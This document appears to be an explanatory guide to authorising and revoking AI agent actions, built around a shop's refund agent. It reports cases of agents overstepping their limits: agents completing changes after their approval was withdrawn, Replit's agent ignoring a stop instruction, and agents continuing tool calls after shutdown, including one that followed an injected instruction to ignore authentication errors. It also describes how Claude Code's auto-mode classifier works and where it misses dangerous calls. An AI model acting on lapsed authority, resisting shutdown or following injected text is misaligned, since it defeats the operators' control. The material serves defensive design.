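Even if the enforcement point checks the manager's approval just before the call runs, she could withdraw it after the check but before the payment service pays. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) closes this gap with commit-time authorisation, in which the system that makes the change permanent checks the authority and makes the change in one indivisible step.

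The rule requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact change. For the refund, a justification has five parts:

- an approval that nobody has withdrawn
- the facts it relied on, such as no earlier refund
- the completion of any earlier steps, such as an inspection of the lamps
- a match between the refund that the manager approved and the one about to run
- a permitted route, for example a task that nobody has cancelled

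If *x* is the current situation, including the exact change, and 𝒞 is the set of available justifications, the rule is:

the change may run ⇔ some J in 𝒞 is valid in x

All five parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose one manager approves the refund when the order record is at version 7. The record then changes to version 8, and a second manager approves the refund but later withdraws her approval. A program that checks each part separately could combine the first approval, which is still live, with the current facts from the second and pay the refund, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every part to carry the same identifier. Computer-checked proofs show that no change can then take effect without a valid justification, provided every change goes through this check.

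If the shop's approvals and payments are in separate systems, the two can't easily act in one step. The approval system can instead issue a reservation, a short-lived permission for this exact refund, which the payment system uses up as it pays. But an unused reservation remains usable until it expires, even if the manager has withdrawn her approval.

In a test with separate approval and ticket systems, checking again just before the change caught approvals that had already been withdrawn but missed all 15 that were withdrawn after the check. With a reservation, the system refused all 15 because the withdrawal came before the reservation was issued.

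Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval didn't cover. Cursor, for example, showed users a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, an approval still worked after a relevant change. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. The advisories show that the problem occurs in real products, but not how often, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw.

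Another experiment tested whether agents notice that they have lost their authority. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or a related condition changed. The agent received either no signal, a notice or a tool for looking up the status. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36 unless stated otherwise, in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change:

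| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. The first column partly reflects the design, since the agent could not discover the change in 22 of the 36 runs. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered it with its ordinary tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in eight and Sonnet in nine. The status tool helped only when the model used it, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12.

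Even a careful model can't help if the facts change after its last turn. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can hold a call for approval, but it doesn't recheck the facts when the call resumes. In 23 runs where the facts changed during the wait, it carried out all 28 pending changes without authority. With Santos-Grueiro's check added, the system refused all 28. In separate timing tests, the check typically took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program enforcing the same policy, a delay far shorter than the wait for a manager.

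The shop's ordinary performance tests might not reveal the problem. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, gave full marks to all 13 runs in which an agent completed a task after its permission had been withdrawn, because it checks only the final state of the database.

The check can also be too strict. When Santos-Grueiro tied approvals to the whole record, a change to an irrelevant field was enough to block a call. The shop should tie the refund's approval to the amount paid and any earlier refunds, but not to the delivery notes. Otherwise a colleague who corrects a spelling mistake in the notes could cancel the approval.

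### Waiting without blocking other work

The manager may take ten minutes to answer, and the agent has other customers waiting. The enforcement point can return a request number with the status "pending" so the agent can move on to the next message. Zhu and colleagues' protocol similarly lets the agent check whether someone has confirmed or cancelled its draft.

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), an OpenID Foundation standard generally known as CIBA, defines a way to obtain approval on a separate device, usually a phone. One of its examples is a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer at the counter. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the same foundation, recommends CIBA for agents because they can continue working while they wait for approval.

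At the shop, the enforcement point would send a request to the identity provider, the service through which staff sign in. The provider immediately returns a request number and an expiry time, then contacts the manager's phone. The enforcement point can receive the answer in three ways:

| Mode | How the answer arrives | Use that South suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | The enforcement point asks repeatedly, by default at least five seconds apart | Batch work |
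| Ping | The provider announces that the answer is ready, and the enforcement point collects it | Less network traffic |
| Push | The provider sends the full answer | Fastest response |

If the manager takes ten minutes, polling every five seconds means about 120 requests. The provider can hold each request open for 30 seconds, which reduces this to about 20. The shop has only 20 high-risk calls a day once small refunds run without approval, so polling is adequate. With polling, the shop also doesn't need to run an address that accepts incoming messages, which ping and push require.

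CIBA establishes who approved a request, but it doesn't replace the digest. A successful request produces an access token, which the core standard doesn't tie to a £5,000 refund for one order. CIBA offers an optional message on both devices so that the manager can match the prompt to the request. South expects such messages to provide rich context, but Fernandez and colleagues recommend a short, plain text such as a code. The shop should therefore show the details in its own approval application. The enforcement point should receive the token, keep it from the agent and issue the single-use approval itself.

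An attacker who can trigger approval requests could flood the manager with prompts until she accepts one. CIBA can defend against this by requiring the user to supply a secret code before a prompt reaches the phone.

The agent has to treat a pending call as unfinished, or it may tell the hotel that the money is on its way. It should also leave the order alone while it waits, since its own changes could invalidate the approval. A program that stops everything to wait for a reviewer can also lose its session. On AWS's AgentCore service, such a program stops answering health checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes.

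### When nobody answers

Every request needs a deadline, or the call could wait forever. This deadline is separate from the approval's expiry. The shop might give the manager 30 minutes to answer, then allow 15 minutes from her approval for the refund to run. The sample response in CIBA gives the user only two minutes, which is too short for a manager in a meeting.

When the deadline passes, AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer, escalating to management or applying a safe default, usually blocking the call. At the shop, the request could go to a deputy after 15 minutes and lapse after 30. The deputy should have the authority to approve refunds of this size and should sign in under her own name, because using the manager's login would record the wrong approver. The system should cancel the request to the manager when it sends one to the deputy, so that the manager can't approve the same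 refund later. If the cancellation fails, the shared idempotency key prevents a double payment.

If neither of them answers, the enforcement point should fail closed. UT Austin warns developers never to treat an operator's unavailability as implied permission. For the hotel, failing closed means a late refund, which the shop can put right with an apology. It can do much more harm elsewhere, for instance when an agent asks to shut down a server that is leaking customer data. UT Austin allows an emergency route for such cases, with a stronger identity check, more detailed logging and a review afterwards.

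A busy manager may prefer to give a standing approval by clicking "always allow". AWS accepts these for routine operations if each one is limited to a specific command, form of arguments or resource. Standing approvals for higher-risk operations should be either ruled out or regularly reconfirmed. A standing approval for all refunds would in effect remove refunds from the high-risk tier.

A refusal should also help the agent decide what to do next. UT Austin recommends returning the reason, the current state and a proposed new request, without running that request. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents fixed software bugs but weren't told that they had lost permission to publish to the live system. Their instructions named a separately authorised test system as the alternative. After the refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to the test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped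 in the other. The shop could likewise instruct its agent to tell the hotel that a manager will reply the next day.

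## Do reviewers catch the dangerous calls?

Holding the hotel's £5,000 refund for approval protects the shop only if the manager rejects refunds that shouldn't be made. In experiments, people have approved many of the dangerous actions researchers showed them.

### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and decided which of the agent's commands could run. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

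Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but so could differences between testers, because those who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because the same article announces that an automated reviewer will replace most prompts.

The milder finding that people miss about a third of risky commands comes from a browser game, not a research paper. Players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. The game's author analysed more than 40,000 runs, with 409,000 decisions, in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The miss rate depended on the kind of threat:

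| Kind of command | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete the whole file system | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Add a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contact an unknown address | 33.4% |
| Outside the scope of the task | Read stored cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players most often missed the danger in "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of them approved. The command runs a script stored in another file, and the log just above the prompt showed that this script sent data to an outside address. Players also wrongly blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time.

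About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew they were looking for threats. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session and had no warning, which is closer to ordinary work. These differences may explain much of the gap between the two results.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people read the prompts, since the share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among the others.

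These answers are self-reported, and the sample isn't representative. Wu, Wermke and colleagues recruited participants through social media and a paid survey site and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful responses. The survey also can't show how many of the unread requests were dangerous.

Some users stop reading prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

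### Earlier evidence from browser warnings

People clicked through computer warnings long before AI agents existed. A 2013 paper by Akhawe and Felt studied 25.4 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption, according to Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), a vendor's article that collects such evidence. Many of those clicks may have been harmless, since a legitimate site with an expired certificate also triggers a warning. The percentage doesn't show that repetition caused the clicks.

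Digital Applied also cites research that deals more directly with repetition. A 2020 review of eye-tracking and brain-imaging studies found that attention starts to fall after two or three exposures to a warning. A review of 17 clinical papers found that staff overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. The wide range suggests that an alert's design and setting greatly affect how often staff override it.

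### What an approval rate can and can't show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic takes such high rates as a sign of reflexive clicking, but a good reviewer would also approve most requests if most were harmless.

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 calls, of which one is harmful. The reviewer refuses 70% of harmful calls and 5% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, and the table gives the average result:

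| | Calls | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Harmless | 99 | 4.95 | 94.05 |
| Total | 100 | 5.65 | 94.35 |

This fairly capable reviewer approves 94% of calls, a rate between Anthropic's two figures. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The approval rate therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are careful, and an experiment with planted commands is much better evidence.

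Of the 5.65 refusals, 0.7 are correct, or about one in eight, and the rest delay useful work. If only one call in 1,000 is harmful, about one refusal in 72 is correct. A reviewer whose refusals are almost always wrong will probably refuse less often, even without getting tired.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its requests to run a single action. The rejected plans show that people are willing to say no to an agent. The difference doesn't prove that they neglect requests to run single actions, because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

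### How Claude Code's auto mode judges a call

The main alternative to a human reviewer is an automated one. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a check by a language model. Since version 2.1.283, terminal sessions start in this mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode sorts calls into three tiers. Calls that can't change anything, such as file reads, run immediately. Edits to project files also run immediately, because a developer can review and undo them. All other calls, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them.

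The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. Only blocked calls go to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. If it still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad call and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach it. A separate filter scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent. The drawback is that the classifier lacks context. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

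The checker in OpenAI's Codex also reads shortened tool results and can run read-only queries, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). This gives it more information but exposes it to any hostile text in those results.

Anthropic published error rates for an early version of auto mode:

| Test | Number of calls | After stage one | After both stages |
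|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (real calls by staff) | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous calls missed (real cases of an overeager agent) | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous calls missed (artificial data leaks) | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it reflects only nine missed calls, and a true rate from about 9% to 30% would fit the data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

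With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, about two in three refusals would be right if one call in 100 were harmful, and about one in six if only one in 1,000 were. Most of the difference from the invented reviewer comes from the low false-alarm rate.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the newer auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier. After changes based on the first attacks, the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't give a new false-alarm rate with these results, so the changes may also have made the classifier block more harmless calls.

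Two other comparisons in the same article are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In a separate test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded when Claude ran without permission checks, though, so auto mode had little room to improve on that.

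Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the shop, this supports having a classifier screen the agent's routine commands and a person review the large refunds.

### Guard models

An operator can also use a guard model, a model trained specifically to judge whether an agent is behaving safely. *AgentDoG2* (2026) presents a family of these from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They have 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), small enough to run with little compute.

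Two versions, AgentDoG2 and AgentDoG-Jev, read the record of a whole run and judge whether it was safe. The laboratory's diagnostic categories cover the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm. A third version, AgentDoG-Step, judges individual steps. It suits an enforcement point best, because a verdict on the whole run may come after the shop has already paid the refund. The whole-run versions are better suited to later audits and can detect harm that develops over many steps. Runs in the laboratory's test set contain about 49 tool calls on average.

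The laboratory reports that its models outperform GPT-6.1-Sol, and that the fastest is almost 100 times as fast as their predecessor. Its main comparison uses the F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms into a single number. This makes models easy to rank, but an operator needs the two rates separately to work out how many refusals will be right.

### When the command hides its effect

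Any reviewer, human or automated, can miss a dangerous call if the request doesn't show what the call will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common programming command. It deletes old build files in one project, but in another, where somebody has changed the project's settings, it deletes the source code and its history.

Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records what changed and gives a short report to a language model, which allows or blocks the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the previous state.

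The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file, along with 102 harmless versions. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. In its standalone form, Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions. Both the agent and the classifier ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so 62.7% is not the error rate of auto mode as Anthropic ships it. But a better classifier would still have trouble if it saw only the words "make clean", because they don't show which files the command will delete.

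The shop can't use this method for refunds, because a payment can't be tried out and taken back. It can show the reviewer the likely consequences instead.

### Clearer previews

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the usual approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

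The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people for each screen. Every participant judged six harmless and six unsafe requests:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
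| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed in plain words that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the log entries behind this statement. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from organising those facts is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the data are also compatible with a small loss.

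Even with the best screen, participants approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of all requests were unsafe and they had good reason to be suspicious. They also refused 14.2% of the harmless requests. At those rates, if one call in 100 were harmful, only about one refusal in 20 would be correct.

The preview must also be correct. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer reading the summary would have seen no sign of the violations the monitor missed.

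For the hotel's refund, a useful screen would show that the shop is about to refund the full price of 100 lamps and that none have been returned. The developer survey gives this approach some support, since developers who inspected the exact changes to files were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review.

### Fewer prompts

If repetition wears reviewers down, asking them less often should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

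| Who decided | Participants | Average prompts | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the person if the model was unsure | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the model removed eight harmless actions and sent all seven excess ones to participants. Participants should therefore have refused seven of the ten remaining prompts, but they approved 46.1% of the excess actions. In the third group, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent then asked, they approved 66.8% of the excess actions.

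The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, probably too short for much fatigue to develop, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a working week. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, since at least 84% in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the results suggest that removing the harmless requests won't make people refuse the others. Anthropic's testers also approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session.

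A system can also reduce prompts by learning from past approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a tired manager approves 50 refunds without reading them, a system that learns from her clicks will start paying similar refunds automatically.

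### A second reviewer

Two reviewers should catch more harmful calls than one does, provided they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose the shop has two people with the invented rates from the earlier example, and either can refuse a call. If their errors are independent, they miss only 9% of harmful calls instead of 30%. They also refuse 9.75% of harmless calls, nearly twice as many as one reviewer does, and only about one refusal in 12 stops a harmful call.

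Two reviewers' errors are often not independent, because both may read the same misleading screen and each may rely on the other to check properly. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of this with one human and one automated reviewer. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% that auto mode stopped alone.

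The testers were poor reviewers, so two attentive managers might do much better. The shop could also, for example, have one manager look at the photographs of the broken lamps while the other compares the refund with the hotel's payment and earlier claims.

### Requiring proof of understanding

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes a stricter kind of approval than pressing a button in his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Before a consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone, the AI would have to ensure that a person understands the reasons, benefits and drawbacks. It might need to teach the person some background and set a quiz.

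Schulman calls the idea preliminary and deeply flawed. He expects pressure to abandon it because it slows work down. He worries most that regulators would use such a rule to stop AI from doing useful jobs, and he compares this with New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because their union lobbied to keep them.

Schulman wants the model itself to enforce the limit, but Replit's agent ignored an instruction to stop, so the shop's enforcement point should hold the call until the manager passes the quiz. The agent would also teach the lesson and write the quiz. If a dishonest customer has misled the agent, the manager could learn the same false story and answer every question correctly. Questions based on the shop's own records, such as how many lamps the hotel has returned, would be safer.

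In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people understood requests better on the screens where they approved fewer unsafe ones. Comprehension rose from 57.1% with the short description to 81.7% with the consequence screen. This is encouraging, but the screens also changed what people saw, so a quiz might not have the same effect.

### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes systems for recruitment and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), interpret and override their output, and stop them. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It doesn't set a minimum share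 of errors that overseers must catch.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but Article 14 applies later. Digital Applied gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for safety components of products covered by Annex I. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so businesses should check the amended timetable. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk in any case.

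Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to decide when an agent needs human approval, for example before an irreversible action, and to check whether human oversight remains effective over time.

The shop could do this by placing a fake bad refund in the manager's queue from time to time, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and making sure the payment service can never pay it. One test a week would give about 50 results a year. If she approved 20 of those 50 fake refunds, the shop would know its approval step needs fixing, whatever her overall approval rate.

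## How does a cached heartbeat authorise a medium-risk call?

The shop's agents make about 9,600 changes to orders a day that nobody approves beforehand, even if managers carefully review every large refund. For each change, the enforcement point checks that the agent has a current lease. The lease expires when the heartbeats stop, so the shop can stop an agent without getting a message to it.

### Leases on files

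Leases come from file storage. In the 1980s, workstations kept local copies of files from a shared server, and a copy went out of date when somebody changed the original. Checking with the server before every read was safe but slow. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed that the server grant the workstation a lease on a file, a limited time, say ten seconds, during which the file can't be changed without the workstation's approval. The workstation can read its copy without checking until the lease expires, and then it has to renew.

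When somebody wants to change the file, the server requests consent from every leaseholder. If a workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for its lease to expire and then makes the change. It couldn't do this if the permission had no end date. The Andrew file system of the same period in effect granted leases that never expired, so a workstation that lost contact could keep using old data until its next check, up to ten minutes later.

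Gray and Cheriton had the server regularly broadcast lease renewals to all workstations for system files that everyone used. To change one of these files, the server left it out of the next broadcast and waited for its lease to expire. Heartbeats for AI agents work much the same way. Gray and Cheriton estimated that ten-second leases cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked with the server every time.

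An agent's lease has to satisfy a third party, the service that receives the call. An ordinary signed token only partly does this. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that a valid signature and expiry date show that a credential was issued and hasn't been altered, but not that it is still in force. Help Net Security's *ZeroID* describes an agent identity platform with this gap. Services can check its tokens locally to save time, but that check doesn't cover revocation. A heartbeat fills the gap with a second signature that is only seconds old.

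### What each side signs and checks

Deochake's Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials involve a parent program, the child agents it starts, and a verifier that receives the agents' calls. At the shop, the verifier is the enforcement point in front of the order system.

The protocol divides time into numbered periods, for example of ten seconds each:

period = ⌊current time ÷ heartbeat interval⌋

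In each period, the parent signs a hash of the period number and its own public key. The resulting heartbeat is about 168 bytes. It contains nothing specific to any one agent, so the parent needs only one signature per period whether it has ten agents or 10,000.

The software around each agent keeps the latest heartbeat. When the agent wants to change a delivery address, the verifier sends it a challenge, which is a random number. The agent's software signs the challenge together with the heartbeat, using the agent's own key, and returns the result with the agent's credential. The verifier then makes four checks:

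| Check | What it stops |
|---|---|
| The heartbeat is recent enough | Calls from an agent whose parent has shut down |
| The parent's signature is valid | Forged heartbeats |
| The credential names this parent's key | Heartbeats borrowed from another parent |
| The agent's signature covers this challenge | Replays of an earlier proof |

The verifier needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it doesn't have to contact a central server. In the faster of Deochake's two implementations, signing a heartbeat, building a proof and checking it take a total of 0.26 milliseconds.

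The four checks don't establish that the credential is genuine. The part that names the parent's key is a hash of public information, so an outsider with a captured heartbeat could invent an agent and compute a matching credential. The verifier must first check the issuer's signature on the credential. Deochake's version for OAuth tokens includes this step.

The parent can stop all its agents by no longer signing heartbeats, or stop one agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. The second method is weaker because all agents under the same parent use the same heartbeat, so the excluded agent can still pass all four checks if another agent gives it a copy. The shop could avoid this by giving each agent its own parent key, or by also listing stopped agents at the enforcement point.

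### How long a stopped agent can continue

Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds and the verifier accepts heartbeats up to three periods (30 seconds) old. The parent signs heartbeat 100 at 12:00:00, and the operator shuts the parent down a moment later. The verifier accepts heartbeat 100 during period 100 and the three periods after it. Period 103 ends at 12:00:40, so the agents can keep making calls for 40 seconds.

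If the operator had shut the parent down just before 12:00:10, when heartbeat 101 was due, the agents would have had only about 30 seconds left. The heartbeat interval therefore adds up to ten seconds to the maximum age. A slow clock at the verifier adds its own error. If it is one second behind, period 103 ends one second late. The bound is the sum of all three:

revocation window ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

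30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds

At 400 changes an hour, the shop's agents would make four or five more changes in those 41 seconds. But that period only begins when the parent stops, and Deochake points out that the total exposure also includes the time it takes someone to notice a problem. If the shop needs ten minutes to notice that its agents are changing the wrong addresses, about 67 changes will already have gone through. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that jobs another system accepted before the deadline may also still run.

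### What the experiments found

With ten-second heartbeats, Deochake measured a revocation window of 39.2 seconds, and the bound was 40. With two-second heartbeats, the window was 7.8 seconds and the bound was 8. He also cut an agent off from the network after it received one heartbeat. The verifier accepted that heartbeat until it was three periods old and refused it at four. Because the verifier is designed to refuse old heartbeats, these results mainly confirm that the program follows the formula.

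In one test with three levels of agents, the verifier refused the lowest agent after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated bound of 8 seconds. Deochake counts this as a pass. The excess could be a measurement delay, but an operator with a strict deadline should leave some margin.

In a larger test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off all the others within 16 seconds, below the 20-second bound. Checking an agent deep in the hierarchy takes more work, because the number of signatures grows with the number of levels.

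In Deochake's runs with GPT-4o-mini, the heartbeat check raised the total time for five software tasks from 19,561 to 19,700 milliseconds, or by 0.71%. This difference is small compared with the ordinary variation in a model's response time, so the directly measured 6.5 milliseconds per tool call is a more reliable figure.

In the shutdown test, five agents kept making tool calls after Deochake stopped the program controlling them. With an ordinary one-hour token, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds he reports on. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

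The heartbeat didn't slow the agents, which made about four calls a second in both cases, so the number of calls depended on how long they could continue. The test capped the revocation window at 20 seconds, half the 40 seconds Deochake recommends. At that rate, the recommended window would allow about 160 calls, nearly as many as the 175 under the ordinary token. The benefit is much clearer over the full hour, in which the agents with the ordinary token could have made about 14,000 calls.

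In another test, an agent read a prompt injection instructing it to ignore all authentication errors and continue. When the only defence was a guardrail in the agent's own software, the agent made 20 calls after shutdown. With heartbeats, the agent still tried to continue, but the verifier rejected all ten attempts.

### Where the 90-fold gain comes from

Deochake reports that heartbeats shorten the revocation window 90-fold. This is 3,600 seconds, the longest token lifetime in his range, divided by 40. The gain is much smaller against shorter permissions:

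| Alternative | Longest revocation window | Gain with a 40-second window |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 3,600 seconds | 90-fold |
| 15-minute token | 900 seconds | 22.5-fold |
| Five-minute token | 300 seconds | 7.5-fold |

Five-minute tokens are a realistic alternative to heartbeats. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests them as one way to make revocation work. Agents must renew each token when it expires, which adds some delay and requires a connection to the issuer. At the shop, a stopped agent could make about 33 more changes in five minutes, compared with four or five under heartbeats.

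The shop could also ask a central server about every call. While the connection works, this can reveal a revocation almost immediately, without waiting for a heartbeat to age. But it adds a network request to each call and makes the shop depend on the server. The settings determine whether calls go through when the server is unreachable, although Deochake objects that such queries let them through. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure, the component that runs actions refuses the most consequential ones if it can't get fresh revocation data.

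For an operator with a reliable central server, heartbeats save time and network traffic but don't shorten the window. They are most useful when the connection to the server is slow or sometimes fails.

### Lost heartbeats

The network can also lose heartbeats while everything else works. The verifier can't distinguish this from a shutdown, so it refuses a legitimate agent whose heartbeat is too old.

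Deochake simulated 100 agents over 100 periods at different rates of heartbeat loss. When the network lost 10% of heartbeats, the verifier wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. He says the rate is low because an agent has to miss four heartbeats in a row. But the probability of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, so the simulated rate is 15 times as high as his explanation predicts.

The start of the simulation probably accounts for the difference. An agent that begins without a heartbeat is refused in the first period if it misses just one. In the second period it takes two misses, in the third it takes three, and only from the fourth period on does it take four. If *p* is the share of heartbeats lost, the average over 100 periods is:

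(p + p² + p³ + 97p⁴) ÷ 100

This formula fits all the simulated rates well:

| Heartbeats lost | Four misses in a row | Formula with start-up | Deochake's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.0006% | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.16% | 0.40% | 0.39% |
| 30% | 0.81% | 1.20% | 1.24% |

If this explanation is right, the shop can prevent most false refusals by giving each agent a heartbeat at startup. At 10% loss, the shop could then expect about one false refusal a day among its 9,600 medium-risk calls.

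Both calculations assume that losses are independent, but real networks often fail for a period. An outage of 40 seconds would stop every agent, even if single heartbeats rarely go missing. In another of Deochake's simulations, where each agent passed heartbeats on to three others, the verifier refused 10.8% of attempts whatever the rate of loss, because about 11% of the agents had no route to the source. With five contacts each, there were no false refusals even at 10% loss.

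Deochake proposes three remedies: sending heartbeats over two separate routes, giving out some in advance, and accepting old ones for a grace period. He says these don't weaken safety, but the last two, unlike the first, lengthen the revocation window. If the agents already have heartbeats for the next three periods when the parent stops, they can continue for up to 70 seconds instead of 40.

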